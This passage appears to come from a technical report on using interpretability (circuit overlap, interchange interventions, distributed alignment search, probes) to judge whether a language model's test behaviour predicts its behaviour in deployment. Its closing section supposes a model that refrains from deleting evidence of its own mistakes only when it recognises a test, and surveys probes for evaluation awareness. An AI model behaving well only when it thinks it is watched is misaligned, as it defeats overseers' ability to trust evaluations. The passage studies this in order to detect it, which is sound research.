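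That core may also have little to do with the answer. On the Mary-and-John task, ablating the neurons that recur leaves accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani looked more closely at Gemma 2 2B using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that represents activations using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. Ablating the 256 features that recur across prompts left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts. The circuits for two sets of sums could likewise overlap because the sums share a layout.

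High reuse isn't a sign of skill either. OLMo-2-1B's developers published versions of the model from throughout its training. Its component circuits had the highest reuse early in training, when its accuracy on most of the six tasks was still near chance.

### Changing the method and the level of detail

Circuits also depend on how researchers find them. Li and Subramani found circuits with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. For the same task and model, the two methods' circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.23 at the component level. Circuits for two different tasks, both found with EAP-IG, averaged 0.56, so the choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. At the neuron level, the two methods' circuits overlapped by 0.16 on average, but by 0.32 to 0.43 for addition.

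The company should therefore never compare a digit circuit from one method with a word circuit from another. It should find both circuits with each method and check whether the conclusion is the same. Li and Subramani's conclusion that neurons are much more specific than components holds under both methods, even though the methods find different circuits.

The company should first check that each circuit can reproduce the model's behaviour on the inputs it came from. If two circuits fail this check, their overlap isn't evidence about the model. Rai and colleagues ran the check on circuits containing 5% of connections. Circuits found with EAP-IG had a median faithfulness of 0.90 on their own data. Those found with plain attribution patching did much worse, with 17 of 59 scoring below 0.3 and four at or below zero.

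Comparing circuits at a different level of detail is a separate check, and it can reverse the result. In the Gemma models, circuits for different tasks share most of their components but almost no neurons, except for the two sets of science questions. Features fall between components and neurons in some respects. In Gemma 2 2B, they were about as specific as neurons but were reused more, at 17% on average compared with 9% for neurons, and at 41% compared with 4% for addition. Features might therefore suit the company's question best in this model, although the autoencoder misses up to about half of the variation in activations at some layers.

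### Testing whether a circuit transfers

None of these controls shows how much overlap is enough. For that, researchers need pairs of inputs for which they have separate evidence about whether the mechanism is the same. Rai and colleagues obtained such evidence by finding a circuit on one set of prompts and running it on another. They ran the circuit $C$ normally while every other connection carried values from a prompt with a different answer. If $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, faithfulness is

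$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $G$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ an empty circuit. The score can fall below 0 or rise above 1.

They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: the Mary-and-John task, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and recalling which object is in which box. A variant might replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y", or ask about the last box instead of the first. For variants $i$ and $j$ with prompts $D_i$ and $D_j$, the shortfall when circuit $C_i$ replaces $C_j$ is

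$$\Delta_{i \to j} = f(C_j, D_j) - f(C_i, D_j).$$

A transfer counted as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the variation expected from resampling the test prompts, typically 5.6 percentage points. Across three models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this gave 136 pairs. The count excludes one further pair because an empty circuit did almost as well as the full model, which made the score's denominator nearly zero and the score meaningless.

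| Two circuits found on | Number of pairs | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of connections | – | 0.026 |
| Variants that fail to transfer in either direction | 7 | 0.45 (median) |
| Variants that transfer in both directions | 43 | 0.54 (median) |
| Variants that transfer in one direction only | 86 | 0.55 (median) |
| Two halves of the same variant | – | 0.58 |

The circuits that failed in both directions overlapped only slightly less than the others. Their median overlap is more than three quarters of the way from chance to the ceiling. That median comes from only seven pairs, and three of them involve the same change, from names to letters, in different models.

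Individual pairs show that no single threshold would work. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the circuit for sums such as "10 + 50 =" and the circuit for questions such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40?" overlapped by only 0.35. That is a lower overlap than in six of the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other's prompts, yet at least one of these two arithmetic circuits did work on the other's prompts. Both variants use digits, so the result doesn't answer the company's question about number words.

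The Jaccard index also can't show the direction of transfer, because it is the same whichever circuit comes first. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues compared prompts about the first of eight boxes with prompts about the last. On last-box prompts, the last-box circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93, while the first-box circuit had only 0.27. On first-box prompts, the last-box circuit did at least as well as the first-box circuit. The company mainly needs to know whether the circuit from its test works on users' inputs. If the users' circuit works on the test but the test's circuit doesn't work on users' inputs, real use may require something that the test never exercised. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a circuit for sums of three numbers also worked on sums of two, but the circuit for sums of two worked only on sums of two. A test containing only two-number sums would be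 a poor basis for claims about longer ones.

A failed transfer is a more direct warning than low overlap, because it shows that the parts found on the test can't account for the model's behaviour elsewhere. It does not prove that the model uses two unrelated algorithms, though. The circuits might implement one procedure with a few different connections, or the method might have missed an important connection in one variant.

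### When one circuit contains two mechanisms

Every comparison so far assumes that the prompts on each side use one mechanism. Rai and colleagues tested what happens when they don't. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. The box circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. The two tasks are therefore a good example of tasks with different mechanisms.

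They then mixed the two sets of prompts in equal parts and looked for a single circuit. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, which did not reveal a problem. But 15% of its connections came only from the addition circuit, 55% only from the box circuit and 28% from both. The procedure had averaged each connection's score over all prompts and kept the highest-scoring connections, so the circuit combined parts of both mechanisms.

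Raw logs could easily mislead a company if they mix formats that the model handles differently. Suppose the company's test contains only sums written in digits, while users send sums written in digits and in words. The circuit from the logs will contain much of the digit circuit, so its overlap with the test circuit will look high, and the test circuit may also seem to work on the logs on average. Neither result would show that the model uses a different mechanism for sums written in words. If a format is rare in the logs, its mechanism may hardly affect the average scores and so may not appear in the circuit at all.

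Rai and colleagues propose a method that records how much each connection contributes on each prompt, groups prompts with similar patterns, and finds a separate circuit for each group. It doesn't use task labels. On a mixture of two tasks in GPT-2, it formed seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task.

The method was less reliable at finding differences within a task. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, it mostly put the two variants into different groups. The circuits for these groups worked on clearly different prompts in four of the seven pairs, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern. Dividing the prompts at random also produced circuits that worked on different prompts in two of the seven. For the other pairs, grouping by contribution was not consistently better than random division. Rai and colleagues also specified the number of groups in these tests, which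 a company examining its logs wouldn't know.

They therefore treat the groups as hypotheses. The company could pool its test sums with users' sums, let the method group them, and check whether the groups divide the sums by source or by format. If one group consisted almost entirely of users' sums, the company would have good reason to examine and mark those sums separately. If every group contained both kinds, the company could not conclude much, because the method often misses differences within a task.

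### Language and arithmetic

Other researchers have found circuits that follow the boundaries between tasks fairly well. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for ten tasks in five models. Half the tasks tested the form of language, such as grammar, and half tested abilities that people exercise through language, such as reasoning and recalling facts. Circuits from the two groups overlapped little, but so did circuits for different form tasks. The two groups separated more clearly when the researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuits for form did better on other form tasks than on reasoning or facts, and circuits for reasoning and facts did better on each other's tasks.

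Kisako and colleagues compared language with arithmetic and controlled for wording. They gave models ordinary calculations and grammar tasks, and also asked which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first and which word is the head of the lowest phrase in "many students study". Both questions are about how smaller units combine into larger ones. The circuits for arithmetic and language were still largely separate, both in the connections they contained and in how well each could do the other's task.

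These results can be consistent with Li and Subramani's finding that components aren't specific to a task, because Kisako and colleagues compared connections, whereas Li and Subramani counted components. Two tasks can use the same MLP blocks but pass information between them along different routes, so their circuits can share components and still differ in their connections.

The studies also test circuits in opposite ways, either by removing a circuit or by running it alone. For example, addition and grammar might share 15 components and each need 5 more of their own. Switching off either circuit removes the shared 15 and ruins both tasks, so the specificity gap is zero. But if researchers run only the addition circuit on grammar, it fails because the 5 grammar components are missing. The same model's circuits can therefore look unspecific when removed and separate when run alone. Li and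 Subramani's example of Llama-3.2-3B is consistent with this. All six of its task circuits share 17 components, including an attention head that attends mostly to the digits, names or other content of the prompt, whatever the task.

The level of detail could also explain a disagreement that matters more to the company. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kisako and colleagues found similar circuits for numerals and words, but de Varda and colleagues found that the circuits for digits and English words shared only a quarter of their neurons. The model may route information between the same large components in both formats but use different neurons inside them. A company that measured only the connections between components could then wrongly conclude that its test on digits also covers words.

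Kisako and colleagues' spelling-out task could serve as a control for this, because it keeps the numbers and symbols but removes the arithmetic. The company can find a circuit for spelling out its sums written in digits and compare it with the circuit for solving them. If these two circuits overlap as much as the circuits for adding in digits and adding in words, the shared parts may have more to do with reading numbers than with adding them.

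## Testing whether the shared parts do the same work

Even if the company's model uses some of the same neurons for "44 + 22" and "forty-four plus twenty-two", those neurons may do different jobs in the two sums. What a neuron contributes depends on what earlier layers have put into the residual stream, and its effect depends on which later components use that contribution. For example, a group of neurons might signal that the model has to carry a 1 when the numbers are written as digits, but become active on words because a number word is long. An overlap score can't distinguish such a group from one that does the same job in both formats.

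Ablation can't easily distinguish them either, because switching the neurons off could make both answers wrong whatever the neurons do. A more informative test is to give the neurons a different value and check for a specific wrong answer. If they signal a carry, copying their activations from "37 + 15", which needs a carry, into "44 + 22", which doesn't, should change the answer from 66 to 76. If copying the same activations into "forty-four plus twenty-two" also changes the answer to 76, the company has evidence that the neurons do the same job in both formats.

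### Interchange interventions

Researchers call this kind of activation patching an interchange intervention. They write an algorithm that the model might be following, with named intermediate variables. They take the activations thought to hold one of these variables in one run of the model (the source) and patch them into another run (the base). They then make the same swap in the algorithm and check whether the model's answer matches the algorithm's.

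*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) includes a task called PriceTag, in which the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two bounds. The proposed algorithm checks the price against the lower bound, checks it against the upper bound, and answers "yes" if it passes both. With bounds of \$5 and \$10, a swap could go as follows.

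| Run | Above \$5? | Below \$10? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: the item costs \$3 | No | Yes | No |
| Source: the item costs \$12 | Yes | No | No |
| Base, with the lower-bound check from the source | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both original answers are "no", so a "yes" after the swap is hard to explain unless the copied activations hold the result of the lower-bound check. If they held the final answer, the output would still be "no". It would also be "no" if they held the price itself, because \$12 is outside the bounds.

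A failed swap can mean the researchers looked in the wrong place or the algorithm is wrong. Huang and colleagues saw signs that their model skips the upper-bound check when the lower-bound check has already failed. The base run for \$3 would then contain no upper-bound result to combine with the copied value, and the swap might not produce a "yes" even with the right activations.

### Distributed alignment search

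Researchers also have to find the activations that hold a variable. Early methods assigned each variable its own group of neurons and tried many groupings. But a network may spread one variable over many neurons, so *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for directions in the activations instead of groups of neurons.

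Let $r_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{src}}$ be the activations at some place in the model on the two inputs, and let the rows of $Q$ be perpendicular directions of length 1. DAS replaces the base activations with

$$r_{\text{inv}} = (I - Q^{\top}Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^{\top}Q\, r_{\text{src}}.$$

The first term keeps everything in the base run except its values along the chosen directions, and the second adds the source run's values along those directions. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1) in the base run and (1, 5) in the source run, and the variable lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). The base's value along that direction is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6, and the source's is 4.6. The swap therefore moves the base activations 2 units along the direction, to (4.2, 2.6). Both neurons change, but the value along the perpendicular direction stays at 1.8.

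DAS finds $Q$ by trial and adjustment. It makes swaps on many pairs of inputs and adjusts $Q$ to raise the probability of the answer that the algorithm predicts, without changing the model's own weights. Researchers then measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model's answer $y_{\text{inv},i}$ matches the algorithm's answer $y_{\text{cf},i}$:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[y_{\text{inv},i} = y_{\text{cf},i}\big].$$

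If 93 of 100 swaps give the predicted answer, IIA is 0.93. DAS searches for directions that make the swaps succeed, so researchers have to measure IIA on new pairs, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the network and in the algorithm. In practice, researchers can test only a sample of these interventions.

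On both tasks in the original paper, DAS did at least as well as the best assignment of neurons that a brute-force search found. DAS doesn't determine how many directions a variable needs, so researchers have to try several numbers. A later version, Boundless DAS, learns the number during the search. This made it practical to study Alpaca, a language model with billions of parameters, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

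The company could use DAS to find the carry on digit sums alone, then copy carries from digit sums into word sums. If IIA were 0.95 between digit sums but 0.30 from digit sums to word sums, the directions found on the test would not have the same causal role on users' inputs. The company should include only word sums that the model normally gets right, since a swap can also fail because the model misread a number.

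### Looking for the test mechanism on shifted inputs

Huang and colleagues used this kind of check to predict which of a model's answers are wrong. First they used DAS to find the variable through which the model correctly answers familiar prompts. Then they gave it altered prompts and checked whether it still used that variable in the same way. If it didn't, they predicted a wrong answer.

They mainly studied Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on five tasks with two alterations each. They chose alterations that lowered the model's accuracy but left the task itself unchanged.

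| Task | Variable found on familiar prompts | Alterations, with accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The Mary-and-John task | Which of the two names is the answer | Chinese names (98% to 83%); a reworded prompt (98% to 71%) |
| PriceTag | The results of the two checks | A different currency format (96% to 91%); typos (96% to 80%) |
| Naming a city's country (RAVEL) | The country | A prompt in another language (90% to 86%); different worked examples (90% to 78%) |
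| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | The position of the chosen option | New option labels (65% to 60%); a fifth option reading "The correct answer is A" (65% to 55%) |
| Following an instruction to feign ignorance of Harry Potter (UnlearnHP) | Whether to refuse | Longer passages (97% to 96%); a reworded prompt (97% to 92%) |

Their main method is counterfactual simulation. Suppose the model reads a prompt in Japanese and says that Kyoto is in Japan. The researchers copy the country variable from that run into $k$ familiar prompts about cities elsewhere, all of which the model had answered correctly. If $y(x)$ is the model's answer to the new prompt $x$, and $y_i$ is its answer to familiar prompt $i$ after the swap, the score is

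$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[y_i = y(x)\big].$$

If nine of ten familiar prompts now produce "Japan", the score is 0.9. A low score suggests that the model didn't compute the variable in the usual form or that something else produced its answer to the new prompt. The first would violate the third premise, that the mechanism runs on the new input, and the second would violate the fourth, that nothing overrides it. The answer can be wrong even when the score is high, because the model may have learned the wrong country for a city and retrieved it in the normal way.

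When a task's answer depends on the prompt, the researchers use the algorithm to work out what the model should output. For instance, in the Mary-and-John task, they might copy the value for "the first name is the answer" into a sentence about two other people. The model should then output the first name in that sentence.

Their other method, value probing, needs no swaps after the first stage. The researchers train a classifier on the familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the directions that DAS found. On a new prompt, the score is the probability of the most likely value. For example, the score is 0.98 if the classifier gives 0.98 to "refuse" and 0.02 to "answer", but only 0.55 if it gives them 0.55 and 0.45. A low score suggests that the model represents the variable in an unfamiliar way on that prompt.

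### How well the predictions held up

Huang and colleagues compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes for correctness. They evaluated each by AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

Counterfactual simulation gave the best result on 8 of the 10 alterations and improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse than the other methods that used causal variables. On the Mary-and-John task with Chinese names, its AUC was only 0.611.

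The same task shows that a probe can work on a test and fail later. A probe on the last token of the prompt had an AUC of 0.822 on familiar prompts, but only 0.607 with Chinese names and 0.444 with the reworded prompt, which is worse than guessing. A probe trained on the causal variable, a place in the model that causes the answer, did better, with AUCs of 0.914, 0.806 and 0.665 in the same three conditions. Counterfactual simulation, which swaps values, did better still, with an AUC of 0.999 on familiar prompts and 0.997 with Chinese names.

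Counterfactual simulation's advantage over confidence scores grew as the shift became harder. In one experiment, the prompt contained two worked examples of cities in the same country, followed by a question about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model got 89% right, and the best confidence score did as well as counterfactual simulation, with an AUC of 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy was 72%, and the best confidence score's AUC fell to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation's stayed at 0.931.

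The confidence score also performed inconsistently. One version had an AUC of 0.931 on longer Harry Potter passages but 0.491 when the researchers reworded the prompt. A company that checked the score only on the longer passages could easily trust it too much on reworded prompts.

Multiple-choice exam questions gave the causal methods little advantage. On familiar questions, counterfactual simulation had an AUC of 0.785 and confidence had 0.810. When a distracting fifth option was added, counterfactual simulation had 0.810 and confidence had 0.770. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because the questions range from abstract algebra to international law and share only their format. The algorithm covers how the model turns its choice into a letter but not how it works out the algebra. The method depends on researchers knowing most of the mechanism, which they rarely do for the tasks people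 want a language model to do.

High IIA didn't guarantee good predictions either. On familiar prompts, variables with higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but not when IIA was close to 1. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model computes them easily even when it answers incorrectly. In the company's case, a variable that holds the two numbers to be added could pass every swap test without showing whether the model will add them correctly, so the company would do better to look for a variable later in the calculation.

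The AUCs can also make the method look more useful than it would be in deployment. The researchers tested it on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Imagine a threshold that catches 80% of wrong answers and also flags 20% of right ones. In a balanced set, 80% of flagged answers would be wrong. But if the model made mistakes on only 4% of prompts, as it did on the longer Harry Potter passages, the figure would be

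$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.8}{0.04 \times 0.8 + 0.96 \times 0.2} \approx 14\%.$$

Checking the flagged answers would still be better than checking a random sample, where 4% would be wrong. But each score requires the model to answer $k$ additional prompts, and the researchers left their one 70-billion-parameter model out of this part of the study because of the compute required. DAS also assumes that variables lie along straight directions, which may not hold in every task.

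### Small models that learn different rules from the same data

Counterfactual simulation requires running the model on the shifted input. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) instead tried to predict a model's behaviour on new inputs using only its internals on familiar inputs. They trained 270 small transformers, with one to three layers each, to label strings of parentheses as true or false.

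Two rules fit the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also match an earlier opening one. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing parentheses up to position $j$ in a string of length $n$, the nesting rule requires

$$o(n) = c(n) \quad\text{and}\quad o(j) \ge c(j)\ \text{for every } j.$$

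Both rules classify "(())" as true and "()))" as false. They disagree on "))((", which has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but in the wrong order. The researchers left strings like this out of training and used 1,000 of them as the new inputs.

Every model labelled at least 99% of the familiar strings correctly, but they differed widely on the new ones. Sixty-six models followed the counting rule on all the new strings, and 28 followed the nesting rule on at least 90% of them. Another 18 labelled a new string true if it began with an opening parenthesis. Those 18 couldn't have been using that shortcut on the familiar strings, because it mislabels half of the false ones.

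All 18 models had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which pushes unneeded weights towards zero. Many other one-layer models seemed to use the shortcut temporarily during training. Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is left over from early training, and that the 18 models learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on new ones. If so, a mechanism with no detectable effect on a test can determine a model's answers in deployment, and researchers who examine only the mechanism that produced the test answers would miss it.

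### An attention pattern that predicts a rule and works against it

To predict which rule a model would follow, the researchers looked at where its attention heads attended from the end of each string. A position is a violation if the string up to that point has more closing than opening parentheses, as at the third position in "())(". Some heads put more attention on violations than on all other positions, and some do the reverse. A head counted as hierarchical if it separated the two in this way on at least 80% of familiar strings that contained both kinds of position.

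Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head labelled most of the new strings by the nesting rule. About a third of the models that labelled most strings this way had no such head. On models set aside for testing, the presence of a hierarchical head predicted this behaviour with an AUC of 0.85.

Predictions based on the training settings alone did better, scoring 0.95, because the number of layers and the weight decay strongly affect which rule a model learns. But when the researchers tested models with a combination of these settings that was absent from the predictor's training data, the score fell to 0.54 for the training settings, close to guessing, and to 0.73 for the attention heads. The attention heads therefore carried information that the training settings didn't, though they also became less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of model.

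Most hierarchical heads belonged to one of two types. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads do so only if the last position is a violation, and otherwise attend more to non-violations. Every new string ends with equal counts, so its last position is not a violation, and a sign-matching head should attend more to non-violations. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently attended more to violations on the new ones, which means their role changed between a test and later use.

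The researchers then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. Models with violation-detecting heads then followed the nesting rule less closely, as one would expect if the heads helped to apply it. Models with sign-matching heads followed it more closely. Sign-matching heads therefore predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule, even though their attention pattern suppressed it. Ablating one head at a time, or replacing its attention with its average pattern, gave the same result.

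However, the reversal appears when researchers classify heads by their behaviour on the new strings. When they classify heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, the only ones they would have before deployment, ablating either type tends to weaken the nesting rule. Some heads that looked sign-matching on familiar strings had become violation-detecting on the new ones, which may explain the difference.

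Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 larger models that turn statements, such as "My dog does like the ravens that do dance", into questions. In the training data, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the same question as moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". An attention head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary on sentences like those in training again predicted which rule a model would follow, with an AUC of 0.76. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% mostly followed the main-clause rule, but the published figures imply that about two thirds of all 79 models did, so knowing that a model has the head improves the prediction only modestly.

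Ablating these heads barely changed the questions the models produced. The pattern predicted the rule but neither supported nor suppressed it. The researchers present the reversal they found with parentheses as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

### Backup mechanisms

The ablations that changed the parenthesis models' answers on new strings lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and the effects on the two sets had a correlation of just 0.24. The correlation may be weak partly because a fall of 0.6% is six strings out of 1,000, which leaves little variation to correlate. But someone who tested the ablations only on familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

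Li and colleagues propose that the models contain backup mechanisms. Suppose two parts of a model can each detect a badly nested string. Switching off the first leaves the answer unchanged because the second still works. If the second fails on unusual strings, the model depends entirely on the first for those strings, and switching it off ruins the model's answers. The researchers didn't identify the backup parts, so this remains a hypothesis.

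The company has reason to distrust an ablation that has no effect. Switching off a group of neurons may not change the model's answers to digit sums, even if those neurons are essential for sums in words. The company should repeat the ablation on deployment-like inputs. It can also switch off several suspected parts together, in case one compensates for the loss of another.

### Whether the evidence has to be causal

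Huang and colleagues conclude that only features the model uses can reliably predict how it will behave. Li and colleagues found features that predict behaviour without helping to produce it. Both findings can be right because the two groups predicted different things from different evidence.

| | Huang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Which of a model's answers are right | Which rule a model follows |
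| Runs needed on the new inputs | Yes | No |
| Main evidence behind the prediction | A known algorithm and prompts the model answers correctly | Many similar models whose behaviour on new inputs is known |

An attention pattern could predict the nesting rule because the researchers had many models of the same design and already knew how they behaved on the new strings. The reason for the correlation didn't matter, as long as it also held in the next model. Like a record of past releases, correlational evidence is less reliable the less the new case resembles the old ones. A company with one large model doesn't have many similar models to compare. It could train hundreds of small models on sums and look for a pattern that correlates with success on number words, but it would then have to assume that the pattern also predicts success in the large model.

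Researchers can run a causal test on the wrong inputs, even though the test doesn't depend on a population. In the parenthesis models, an ablation's effect on familiar inputs poorly predicts its effect on new ones. Counterfactual simulation avoids this problem because it copies the value from the shifted prompt. The company should therefore copy values from users' sums into test sums, as well as between test sums.

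The parenthesis result also weakens ablation evidence more than causal evidence in general. Flattening a head's attention shows whether the pattern helps or hinders a rule, but not what information the head passes on. A sign-matching head might pass on correct information about violations, which later parts of the model then use badly. An interchange intervention could test this, but the study used only ablations.

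Neither study shows how well these methods would work when nobody knows the candidate rules. The parenthesis models could have learned either of two simple rules, and the researchers designed the new strings to distinguish between them. Li and colleagues expect the approach to be harder in larger models, where single attention heads matter less. Huang and colleagues studied a much larger model, but they relied on algorithms that earlier research had worked out and chose alterations that left the task unchanged, whereas users may change the task without warning.

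### A competition to predict robustness

A competition under way in 2026 is testing whether such predictions are possible for harder problems. The AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) is a contest for AI systems in olympiad-level mathematics. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a companion contest about the models that enter it. Entrants receive a problem, a model that solves it, and a type of change to the problem, such as renamed variables, irrelevant information or typos. They must predict whether the model will still be right after such changes. The correct label is "not robust" if the model fails on most of the altered versions.

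Mathematicians have written each problem's solution as a short program, so the organisers can generate many versions of the problem by changing the program's inputs. In examples chosen to show large effects, rewording one problem lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and typos in another lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. The organisers plan to use 150 problems for development and 30 secret ones for the final test. With at least eight models, this gives about 240 test cases.

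The organisers plan to publish the final leaderboard on 1 December 2026. For now, the main guide to the task's difficulty is two baselines they ran on a sample of problems with one 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the last token of the problem was right 58.4% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The uncertainties are large, at 7.5 and 10.1 percentage points respectively. Neither baseline tests a causal method. The organisers did not choose the probe's position by finding out what causes the answer, and internal signals of that kind did badly under shift in Huang and colleagues' experiments.

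Even a clear winner may not show whether looking inside a model helps. Entrants can use weights, activations, output probabilities and any other behavioural statistics. The models in the secret test also appear in the public data, so an entry could gain accuracy by learning which models tend to be fragile without examining how they solve a given problem. An earlier version of the task on the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* website was more vulnerable to this shortcut because it used just one robust and one fragile model for each problem. With 240 cases, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points, or more if predictions about the same problem tend to be right or wrong together.

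Štefánik and colleagues plan to report accuracy separately for each model and each type of change. If an entry that uses internals told a single model's robust solutions from its fragile ones better than confidence does, that would be much stronger evidence that mechanisms are useful than a high overall score would be.

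## Checking whether the model recognises the evaluation as a test

A model can use the same circuits for a task in a test and in real use and still behave differently, because another part of the model may respond to signs of testing. Suppose the company now sells its model as an office assistant with access to email and files, and wants to know whether it would delete evidence of its own mistakes. In the test, the model reads the emails, finds a chance to delete the evidence unnoticed, and doesn't take it. With a real customer, the same circuits may process the emails and detect the same chance. But if the model left the evidence alone in the test only because the scenario looked staged, the result won't carry over to real use.

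The usual ways of finding circuits can miss the part of a model that makes it behave differently in tests. For example, in attribution patching, a neuron that detects tests scores zero if both prompts in a pair look like tests. Comparing test inputs with deployment-like inputs helps only if the deployment-like inputs don't also look like tests.

Models can often tell evaluations from deployment. As described earlier, GPT-5.2 labelled nearly all transcripts of traditional evaluations as evaluations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested. The paper also cites OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 and Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro as evidence of evaluation awareness in those companies' models.

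An evaluation can still be valid when the model recognises it as a test, just as a student who knows they are sitting an exam still has to do the sums. The company needs to know whether its model holds information about being tested, which a probe can help establish, and whether that information changes the model's behaviour, which steering can help establish.

### Reading the signal with a probe

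To build a probe for evaluation awareness, researchers record activations on prompts that suggest a test and on prompts that suggest real use, then subtract one average from the other. Let $\hat v$ be the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, and let $a_t(x)$ be the activations at token $t$ of a prompt $x$ with $T$ tokens. The prompt's score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} a_t(x)\cdot \hat v,$$

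and a high score means that the activations lie towards the test side.

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) built 480 such probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one for each combination of six training sets and the model's 80 layers. They tested the probes on part of the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), whose prompts are labelled as testing or deployment. The best probe had an AUC of 0.829, where 0.5 is chance. The probe that transferred best to other datasets had an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions, 0.584 for a rule based on prompt length and 0.598 for one based on special characters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each probe's layer using the same SAD questions.

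They then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that researchers use to study deception. It classified 37% of one set as test-like, 81% and 94% of two others, and all of the fourth, which concerned insider trading. If the model also recognises the test-like prompts as tests, its honesty on them is weak evidence of its honesty elsewhere.

Probes find this signal in many open models. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*) tested probes on 35 models and found AUCs of up to 0.86 on SAD. The highest score came from a model with 1 billion parameters, although models of that size were close to chance when asked to classify transcripts as tests or real use. Across models, the strength of the probe signal barely correlated with success at this task (−0.11). So a strong probe result doesn't mean that a model can use the information to answer a question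 about it, let alone to plan around a test.

Heidari and colleagues built probes to detect whether six models, with 7 to 49 billion parameters, recognise a test. They used 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". They then checked whether the probes could tell WildChat conversations from questions in MASK, a benchmark for honesty. In every model, the probe for at least one layer had an AUC above 0.7, but for several layers, especially in the Olmo models, the AUC was below 0.5.

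The Olmo models were also examined at different stages of training. The signal was already present before the models had learned to follow instructions, and it became stronger after the first stage of instruction training. A model can therefore distinguish benchmarks from conversations without having been trained to behave well on tests, perhaps because the two kinds of text look different on the web.

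### Separating tests from their format

Benchmark questions, unlike most users' messages, usually have a rigid layout, such as four lettered options. A probe trained on benchmarks and chats could therefore be detecting the layout. Nguyen and colleagues saw hints of this. Prompts that their probe classified as tests often had more structure, and some real users' maths questions also got test-like scores.

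In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied the purpose and format of prompts separately. She gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct four groups of prompts: ordinary benchmark questions, opening lines of dialogues from a conversational benchmark, unedited user messages, and user messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions. She trained an ordinary probe on the ordinary benchmark questions and unedited user messages, as earlier researchers had done, and a "paired" probe on all four groups.

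| Prompts | Called "evaluation" by the ordinary probe | Called "evaluation" by the paired probe |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Openings of benchmark dialogues | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' messages in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The ordinary probe followed the format almost perfectly. Prompt length doesn't explain this, because Devbunova matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and users' messages. Tone doesn't either, because the probe still classified almost all of the users' messages as deployment after they were rewritten in academic language with the same layout.

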